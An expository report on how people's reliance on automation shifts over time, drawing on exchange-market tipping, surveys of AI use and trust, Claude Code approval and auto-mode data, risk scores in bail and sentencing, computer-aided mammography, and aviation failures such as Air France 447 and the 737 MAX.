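The market tipped because traders want to be where other traders are. In a busy market, a trader can quickly sell 200 contracts near the current price, but in a quiet one the same sale pushes the price down. Each trader who leaves therefore makes the market slightly worse for those who stay.

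Pirrong found that this effect was weak at first. When daily volume fell from 200,000 contracts to 120,000, a trade of a given size moved the price only a little more. When volume fell further to 40,000, the same trade moved the price much more. An exchange could thus lose many customers without much harm to the rest, but once volume was low enough, each further departure affected those who remained.

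Pirrong estimates that a difference of around 3% of total trading costs was enough to tip the market. In January 1998 Eurex capped the total fees that any one user paid, so additional contracts were effectively free for large traders. Eurex's share rose by 17 points that month, its biggest single jump. LIFFE didn't cut its own fees until late March, which fits Euromoney's description of an exchange made complacent by 16 years of success.

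Those fees would have had little effect a few years earlier. The German banks that owned Eurex had sent it their business since 1990, and new terminals in the United States brought in more during 1997. By November 1997 a large trade moved the price about as much on Eurex as on LIFFE, so LIFFE had lost its main advantage. LIFFE's collapse took less than a year, but seven years of slow growth at Eurex had made it possible.

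The usual warning sign, a wider gap between buying and selling prices, didn't clearly appear at LIFFE until May or June 1998, when the exchange had already lost more than 80% of the trading. Large trades had begun to move prices more in March. "At 45 percent you've already lost," Pirrong quotes a former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as saying about an incumbent whose rival keeps growing.

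LIFFE soon announced that it would close its pits and trade only on screens, according to Euromoney's *Chicago exchanges stand tall once more*. That removed the original difference between the two exchanges, but traders had little reason to return to a market with nobody else in it. The result was hysteresis across a whole market. Eurex still dominated German bond futures 15 years later, when LIFFE's new owners planned to challenge it again, according to Parsons and Watkins in *NYSE Liffe challenges Eurex with German govt bond futures*.

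### Why advice rarely has this effect

A doctor who consults an AI about a patient gets the same answer whether or not other doctors use it, though colleagues may influence whether she uses it through example or pressure. A trader, by contrast, can't trade unless others use the same exchange. The Bund market would have a very high s in the equation that Biswas applied to unverified use of AI, because so much of each option's value depends on how many others choose it.

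Strong coupling also keeps traders on the exchange they already use. Eurex entered the US market for Treasury futures in 2003 and gained only a trivial share in its first months. The incumbent in Chicago had cut its fees just before the launch, and Eurex had no group of American banks to supply early business. Pirrong concludes that tipping should be the exception, since an entrant needs both heavy backing and an incumbent that is slow to respond. Reliance on an AI advisor would tip in the same way only if its users benefited much more from one another's use of it than most do now, for instance because firms could deal only with others on the same system.

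Traders who run similar programs can also act together without copying one another. Chaboud and colleagues tested for this by measuring how often computers on EBS traded with each other. Two programs that are both buying yen can't trade with each other, so programs with similar strategies should do so less often than they would by chance. Computers traded with each other less often than chance would predict on more than 95% of days. On 16 August 2007, computers as a group sold dollars aggressively as the yen surged, while the orders that people initiated were almost evenly split between buying and selling.

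That was one extreme day, and the yen had surged similarly before EBS allowed algorithms. The earlier version of the paper found no evidence that algorithmic trading generally made exchange rates more volatile. But the episode shows that a market's orders can swing within minutes while its reliance on programs stays the same.

### What a market share reveals about trust

The automated share of a market's trading volume depends heavily on how often programs trade. Haynes and Roberts found that automated traders in many futures markets typically held a position for much less than a day, and often for less than a minute. Suppose 90 fund managers each trade ten contracts a day by hand, and one program buys and sells ten contracts 105 times. The program accounts for 2,100 of the 3,000 contracts traded, so 70% of the volume is automated, although 90 of the 91 participants make every decision themselves.

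People may also use a system they don't especially trust because the alternative has become too expensive. Bund traders moved to Frankfurt's screens because costs were lower and other traders were moving there, and many still made their own decisions and typed their own orders. In the same months, LIFFE's floor still dominated trading in short-term interest rate futures, and volume in those products grew. An exchange spokesperson told Verity that no electronic platform could yet handle such complex trades. A general change in attitudes to computers would not explain why one product left the floor while the other stayed.

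The type of trade better predicts where people keep control. In futures on the S&P 500 share index, programs handled 77% of the volume in ordinary trades but only 32% in spreads, which combine two or more contracts. Manual trading also increased whenever contracts were about to expire and traders had to move their positions to later contracts. These patterns resemble the radiologists' selective use of AI, though they may reflect how hard these trades are to program as much as doubts about the programs.

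Researchers would need internal records from trading firms to measure trust more directly. These records would have to show how large a loss staff allow a program to make before it must stop, and how often staff stop it sooner. A firm that doubled its loss limits every year would be relying on its programs more each year, even if they had done all its trading from the start.

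## LLM assistants: usage logs and surveys

Market records show how much trading is done by programs, but not what traders think of them. More is known about assistants built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, because surveys cover both use and trust, and company logs show how closely users supervise some of these tools.

### Use at work has grown gradually

The polling company Gallup regularly asks US employees how often they use AI at work. The table combines results from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

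| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

No figure rose by more than five percentage points between these surveys. Daily users also grew from a fifth of all users in the second quarter of 2025 to three tenths in August 2026. But these figures cover the whole national workforce, so they would hardly change if one employee went from never using AI to using it every day within a week.

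Organisations have adopted AI faster than their staff have started using it regularly. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, up from 41% in February, but only 32% used it several times a week.

Even regular use can take up little of the working day. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. AI use accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. If users and non-users work equally long hours, the average user spends about 14% of working time with AI, or five to six hours of a 40-hour week.

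### Developers use AI more without clearly trusting it more

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys software developers every year.

| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust the accuracy of their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | Over 70% | Not available |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | Different question |

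Developers' use of AI tools rose by 17 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 while their trust in the tools fell by ten, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Stack Overflow added a neutral answer to its trust question in 2025, which may explain part of the fall. But that change can't explain why unfavourable views of AI tools also rose, from 6% to 20%. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it.

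Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) describes a huge recovery, with over 87% of developers having some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. The two figures answer different questions. In 2025, developers rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, they chose the statement that fitted them best:

| Statement chosen in 2026 | Share of developers |
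|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four statements that begin "I trust it". A developer who thinks AI is often wrong and so tests everything could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their mind. The surveys therefore can't show whether trust rose or fell in the last year.

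People can find a tool useful without trusting it. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a piece of code by hand and five minutes to test the AI's version. If the AI is wrong half the time, and she writes the code herself when it is, she spends an average of 35 minutes instead of 60. She has good reason to use the AI every day, even though she wouldn't accept any of its code untested.

Developers are also selective about tasks. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, but 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already in service. Frequent users seem to have fewer doubts. In a smaller survey, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users.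 Use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more.

The comparison between years has other weaknesses. The 83% for 2026, which Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) quotes, comes from a reworded question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) says that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process" and now asks people to tick the kinds of tool they use at work. Respondents also choose to take part, and most hear of the survey through Stack Overflow. The number of respondents fell from nearly 50,000 in 2025 to about 31,000 in 2026. Developers who now take their questions to an AI may no longer see the survey, so it could understate both use and trust.

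Some of these surveys show fast changes. The share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, although the later figure comes from a smaller survey. Among web developers, the average share of code written by AI doubled in a year, from 28% to 56%, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post about a survey of 7,258 people. The biggest growth was among developers who get more than 75% of their code from AI.

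That growth at the top could come from sudden switches or from gradual increases, and two yearly surveys can't distinguish between them. If 40 developers in every 100 jumped from 20% to 90% and the other 60 didn't change, the average would rise by 28 points. The top group would also grow if everyone moved up a little each month and more of them passed 75%.

### Testing the "steady accumulation of trust"

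Logs from Claude Code record what users did, so they don't depend on memory. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic inferred that trust grew steadily, but the smooth curve combines data from many users, so individuals could still have switched suddenly.

People who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users. The curve covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been more inclined to auto-approve from the start. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 20 of the 80 do, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 43% although nobody has changed their behavior. Auto-approvers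 would have to be three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, so this difference in who reaches that point may explain only part of the rise.

The product also changed as users gained experience. A person's 750th session is more likely than their first to have happened after Opus 4.5 was released. Both new and experienced users could have stopped approving each action because the model was better.

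The logs don't measure users' attitudes, and some of the rise may have nothing to do with trust. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so even users who wanted auto-approval from the first day had to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences.

To settle the question, researchers would need each user's sessions in order, with the date, the model, the type of task and whether auto-approval was on. They could compare the first 50 and latest 50 sessions of users who reached 750, so that users who quit earlier would not skew the comparison. They could also count every user's sessions from the first auto-approved one. If people switch outright, nearly all of the next 20 sessions will be auto-approved. If reliance builds up slowly, perhaps four of the next 20 will be, then six of the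 20 after that. Comparing new and experienced users on the same day and with the same model would separate the effect of experience from the effect of product improvements.

Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code requests across sessions, so it may already have most of these records. Its later study found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but it is less suitable because it analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, which is too few to follow anyone's habits.

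### Standing permissions

Claude Code users can also write a rule that lets certain commands run without approval from then on. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which can change or delete files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

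This looks like the averaging problem in practice. With a new rule, a user switches at once from approving every command it covers to approving none, but the rise across all users is gradual, at one percentage point a week.

Most of the rules were broad. About 5% of users let any shell command run, and another 43% allowed programs that can execute almost any code, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. That leaves fewer than 2% with only narrower rules. The totals don't show whether users more often went straight to a broad rule or started with a narrow one and widened it several times.

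### Longer runs without jumps at model releases

Anthropic also measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

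Turn length increased smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic reasoned that it would have jumped at each release if it depended only on what the models could do. The company concluded that the models could already handle more independence than users gave them, and that experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably all contributed to the increase.

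The smooth trend and Karpathy's account of a sudden change in late 2025 can both be right if people started handing over long tasks in different weeks. The figures are also seven-day averages, which would blur a jump slightly but not spread it over three months.

A few people can also shift this measure. If users start 100,000 turns in a day, the longest 100 determine the 99.9th percentile, and a few dozen enthusiasts could account for all of them. The measure is therefore weak evidence of how the typical user's reliance changed.

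After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, existing users may have been as willing as before to leave the agent alone.

### Why experienced users interrupt more often

Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, which Anthropic interprets as a change in how people supervised the agent. New users approved each action in advance, so they rarely needed to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stepped in when something went wrong. On this view, experienced users still oversaw the agent closely and may have learned when to intervene.

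The same figures could reflect less care before the agent acts. Someone who gives vague instructions and approves nothing in advance will have more to correct later. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). A correction suggests the user was paying attention, but missing context may be something the user should have supplied at the start. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These percentages cover users in general, so they don't show whether experienced users interrupt for different reasons.

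The rate per turn can also be misleading. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, a rise from 5% to 9% means slightly fewer interruptions per minute of work. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, which is why The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that they don't step in much more often.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop may reflect well-calibrated reliance, since people had less to correct. It is consistent with the higher interruption rate among experienced customers, because one figure compares months and the other compares users with different amounts of experience.

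A better test would record when users interrupt the agent. Users who are monitoring it closely should stop it soon after it makes a mistake, often before the mistake does any damage, while users who have become less careful should interrupt later, when they notice that the result is wrong.

Data from other companies' software that runs on Claude also suggest that people supervise less when the work is harder. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved, and Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

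### Approving actions and rejecting plans

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Both careful and careless users could have a 97% approval rate. If 3% of the proposed actions are bad, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%, but so would someone who rejected 3% at random and missed nearly all the bad ones. Anthropic cited these figures when it replaced most prompts with an automated check by default in August 2026. It thinks many users approve by reflex, and in its test with planted commands, most people approved a dangerous one.

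The rejected plans show that these users still make some decisions themselves. A plan covers many actions, so a few minutes reading it can prevent a lot of wasted work, whereas most single actions are routine. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. It does suggest that people can rely almost completely on the AI for one kind of request and much less for another.

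### Checking in ordinary chats

Chatbots don't usually ask for approval, so researchers have to look for signs of checking in the user's next message. Biswas and Lin's *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers, mostly from 2023 to 2025. An AI model sorted 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on without visible doubt.

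The checking was concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five such replies, users in the top tenth checked or disputed in more than 70% of their replies. If every reply had the same 28.7% chance of containing a check, fewer than 3% of conversations would reach that level. But differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so people don't divide into those who always check and those who never do.

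Checking one answer also didn't seem to lead users to check many more. A user who had just checked or disputed an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so again at the next opportunity, but mostly because some conversations contained more checking throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the difference was close to zero in conversations with at least five replies and about four points in those with at least ten. A statistical correction for short conversations raised the estimate to 7.6 points, so there may be some feedback, but it appears weak.

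The topic probably explains some of the differences. People did a lot of checking in 14.0% of conversations where they wanted technical help, but in only 5.2% of those where they wanted help with writing. They could rarely check an answer just by clicking a link. About 32% of the answers appeared to invoke research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

These records can't show whether anyone checked answers less over the months, because Biswas and Lin analysed conversations and didn't track individual users. The records also miss people who looked up the answer elsewhere. A human reviewer agreed with the AI model's labels for about nine in ten of the replies it had marked as checking or disputing, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

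Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users. Two thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, and just over a third said they generally trusted the chatbot's answers. People who trusted it more did not report checking less (the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship).

This null result is uncertain. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, and the data were compatible with values from −0.28 to 0.04. Trust may therefore reduce checking somewhat. The sample was also small and mostly students, and the study used only one question to measure each attitude or habit.

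Both studies suggest that people check selectively. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verified factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. The share of people who say they double-check is much higher than the share of replies in which Biswas and Lin found visible checking, but the two aren't directly comparable. People may check only the answers they intend to act on, and may use a search engine, which wouldn't show up in the chat log. They may also check less than they think. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people's chats and web searches for months.

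## When a law, a payment or a default setting changes

Claude Code's users gained experience while the product improved, so it's hard to tell from its logs why people relied on it more. The cause is clearer when a legislature, an insurer or a software company changes a rule on a known date. Researchers can then compare decisions before and after that date, and ideally also with similar decisions that the rule didn't affect, as they did when the New York Stock Exchange automated trading in some stocks before others. These natural experiments also let researchers distinguish a change in an institution's rules, which can happen in a day, from the response of the people who work under them, who may follow at once, slowly or not at all.

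### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. The state has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version introduced in March 2011, which gave seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for previous misdemeanour convictions. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the category but not the score. That spring, 90% of cases fell into the low or moderate category, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them.

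In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk category and recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones, which carried no recommendation. The law increased decisions without money bail by about 50%. That would raise the rate from 32% to about 48%, so judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it, even though the rule changed for all of them on one date.

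The formula stayed the same, and Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk categories in about 80% of cases. For cases close to the high-risk boundary, Albright attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation alone, after allowing for the other 20%. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, even though a judge would learn almost nothing from their risk category.

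Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. A judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. Reliance can therefore jump without any rise in trust, as it did with the dose program described earlier. The data fit this account but don't measure blame directly, and some judges may instead have felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted.

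In the first study of the law's effects, Megan Stevenson found that it changed bail decisions considerably but increased releases only slightly, and that both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Releases may have risen less because some defendants whose bail a judge waived could have paid it. Albright's estimates cover the period up to 2013 and could average an early peak with a later decline.

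Removing a recommendation can also change behaviour. Albright cites Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not account for the whole drop.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has a longer record of how judges' reliance fades. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a risk score that Virginia introduced across its courts in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. If the score was below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison term, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because the usual sentence still complied with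 the state's guidelines.

Even formal use was incomplete, with only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible receiving a score. Gaps in the data explain part of the shortfall, but some courts evidently skipped the assessment. The state's sentencing commission said courts were more likely to skip it when a prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence.

Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative sentence. That figure overstates the score's influence, because judges would have given some of these defendants alternative sentences anyway. They did so for 16% of defendants who scored above the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac got a better measure by comparing people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

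This gap was widest in the first two years. It was already narrower when the researchers moved their two-year window forward by one year, and in most later periods the data were compatible with no effect. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative sentence fell less steeply, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by the late 2010s. This share probably changed less because it includes people to whom judges would have given an alternative sentence even without a score.

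To explain the decline, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges paid more attention to the score when it was new and training sessions encouraged its use, or that they tried it and didn't find it helpful. In a statewide survey they cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. Average use could therefore have declined because every judge paid slightly less attention to the score or because a few who had relied on it heavily stopped using it.

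Some judges had a good reason to depart from the score, which predicted only reoffending. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to get an alternative sentence than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. A judge who overrides the score because a defendant is young may still agree with its prediction.

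A separate score for sex offenders supports Albright's account of blame. A high score allowed judges to exceed the usual maximum sentence, while a low score had no formal effect. Yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average after the state introduced the score. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt more comfortable being lenient when they could cite a low score as a second opinion.

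### Paying for computer-aided mammography

A higher insurance payment did more than official approval to spread computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to consider. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, but radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

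That is an average rise of about ten percentage points a year, so the sector changed gradually even though the payment changed at once. Each facility had to decide separately whether to buy the software. The whole increase can't be attributed to the payment, because it applied across the country, which left no comparison group. Many facilities were also replacing film with digital images in the same years, which made CAD easier to use.

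Individual radiologists were much closer to all or nothing. Among the 271 radiologists whose records Lehman and colleagues had for 2003 to 2009, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did and 107 sometimes did. Even among the 107, the median radiologist used it for 93% of mammograms. But this is little evidence that individual radiologists changed their habits abruptly, because some of them worked at one site that had CAD and another that didn't. The abrupt change happened when a facility adopted CAD, and radiologists used whatever was available where they were working.

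Using CAD for a mammogram is also different from relying on its marks. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues discuss, CAD would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened and produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would therefore be right to dismiss nearly everything the software flagged, including an average of two to four false marks per woman.

CAD brought no measurable benefit in everyday practice. Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms read with it and 129,807 read without it:

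| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. But the 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, possibly because radiologists pay less attention to areas the software leaves unmarked. An earlier experiment found that they were less likely to call some visible abnormalities suspicious when CAD had missed them. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result for the 107 radiologists because they are a subgroup. The study was also observational, so facilities with and without CAD may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

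Earlier comparisons in ordinary American practice hadn't shown better results with CAD either, though they were smaller and focused on older women. A commentary on the 2015 study by Joshua Fenton, a professor of family medicine, appears in The Hospitalist under the heading *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. The ASCO Post reports an estimate that using CAD for every screening mammogram would cost Medicare more than $67 million a year, adding about 7% to its spending on breast screening.

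The critical studies had no visible effect on adoption. Among facilities with digital mammography, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, according to Radiology Business. The researchers who collected these figures had thought the studies might reduce CAD use.

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017 and included it in the general fee for a mammogram. The facility figures end in 2016, so they can't show whether facilities stopped using it after the change. Continued use would be weak evidence that radiologists valued it, since a facility that already owned the software would save little by removing it. A fall in use to the 2001 level would show that the extra payment had been sustaining its use.

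### A new default in Claude Code

Anthropic changed how people supervise its coding agent by changing one default setting. On 7 August 2026, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions, and the user no longer has to approve each one. In late October, the company began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

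Users had already been moving away from individual approvals for months, steadily adding standing permissions. By the time of the announcement, 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The new default therefore removed a human check for people who had been approving every action, while switching to auto mode added an automated check for people who had been running the agent with none.

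The change didn't affect people who had set their own default or teams whose administrator had set one. Others who had chosen a different mode might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Customers on the Enterprise plan and people who used Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in at first, although Anthropic planned to change their default too. Some organisations had acted earlier, including the health company Garner Health, which had made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

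Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of users who kept the new default or went back to manual approval, so the size of the jump in behaviour is unknown. Research on other defaults suggests that many users would keep it. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation rose sharply, and many employees also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few had chosen before the change.

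People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, they never think about it, or they take it as the company's advice. Effort is probably a minor factor, since a user can leave auto mode by pressing two keys. Implied advice may matter more. Albright's results show that an official recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information, and a programmer whose agent deletes the wrong files can blame the default more easily than a setting they chose. But the Kentucky judges still had to decide every case, whereas a default applies even if the user never makes a decision.

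Many users wanted fewer prompts anyway, so a high retention rate wouldn't prove that the default had a strong effect. Anthropic could estimate the effect by comparing Team users, whose default changed on 14 August, with similar Enterprise users, whose default changed later. If manual approval fell suddenly in the first group but kept changing slowly in the second, the difference would be the effect of the default. Anthropic could also follow the users who approved nearly every action themselves in July, because the default could have changed their reliance most.

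### Why some changes last

| Change | Who decided | How fast formal use changed | How behaviour changed | Whether it reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky, 2011 | State legislature | On one date | Decisions without money bail rose by about half | Partly, as judges returned to old habits |
| Sentencing in Virginia, 2002 | State sentencing commission | On one date, but courts scored only about 70% of defendants who seemed eligible | Judges followed 44% of recommendations for alternative sentences | The effect at the cut-off began to shrink after two years |
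| CAD in mammography, 2002 | Medicare set the payment, and each facility chose whether to buy | Over several years | Most radiologists with access used it for nearly every mammogram, without better results | Not by 2016 |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, 2026 | Anthropic | On one date for new sessions on most individual and team plans | Unknown | Unknown |

Virginia's score took effect across the state at once but lost its influence within a few years, while CAD spread slowly and stayed in use. One likely reason is that judges had to choose the recommended sentence again in each case, and gained little by doing so once the novelty had worn off. CAD was part of the equipment, so facilities would have had to decide to stop using it. Until 2017, stopping would also have meant losing the extra payment they received for each use.

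On this reasoning, auto mode should last longer than the judges' use of risk scores, because it stays on until someone turns it off. But four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways. Judges, for example, also cared about mercy and their own reputations, while most programmers mainly want working code. An organisation's continued use of a machine is also poor evidence that the people who work there trust its advice, since facilities kept CAD for years after large studies had found no benefit.

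## What happens to reliance after a visible failure

A public failure, like a new law or a new default, has a known date, so researchers can compare what people did before and after it. In the laboratory, a single error can sharply lower trust, but people kept using automation after most of its best-known failures. Use fell most sharply when a regulator or an organisation switched a system off.

### Air France 447

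On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected conflicting speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected.

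The captain was resting. The two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they hadn't trained for in flight. The one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. A warning that the wings were losing lift sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. No display showed a wrong speed for much longer than a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

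The airline and the regulators improved the equipment and the training, but they didn't ask pilots to give up the autopilot. Air France had replaced all the probes of that model by 11 June, and that summer it added simulator sessions on flying without reliable speed readings. In December 2010, EASA told crews who lost those readings not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had made sense for 30 seconds. This limited reliance on the autopilot in one rare situation and didn't change its use during the rest of the flight.

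Pilots still relied heavily on automation years later. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Hampton (2016), whose office's audit gave the 90% figure for automated flight time, wrote that pilots had gone from flying manually to mostly monitoring. According to PBS, two of the nine airlines his investigators visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. Without a matching estimate from before 2009, these figures can't rule out a small or temporary dip in reliance.

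Pilots who lost trust in the autopilot after the crash could have done little about it. The FAA's alert notes that some airspace procedures require the autopilot, and it suggests practising manual flight elsewhere or when workload is low. The courts were too slow to have much influence. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, 17 years after the accident.

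### A grounding and a recall

An authority can end the use of a machine abruptly, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots tried to counteract it but couldn't keep control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

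After the first crash, the FAA told crews how to respond to the fault, and airlines kept flying the aircraft. Within days of the second, regulators around the world had grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after 20 months. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots. Crews also had to complete simulator training.

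Use of the aircraft therefore fell to zero almost at once and recovered in stages, as each country's regulator lifted its own ban and airlines brought their aircraft out of storage. Regaining permission also required more than keeping it had, as with the Cessna exemption. But the grounding is weak evidence about pilots' trust. MCAS, which the redesigned aircraft still has, activated automatically, and Boeing hadn't described it to most pilots before the first crash, so they had never chosen to rely on it.

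A recall can leave use almost unchanged. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, his overreliance on the system, and a design that let him stop paying attention. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later included the crash in an investigation of Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars.

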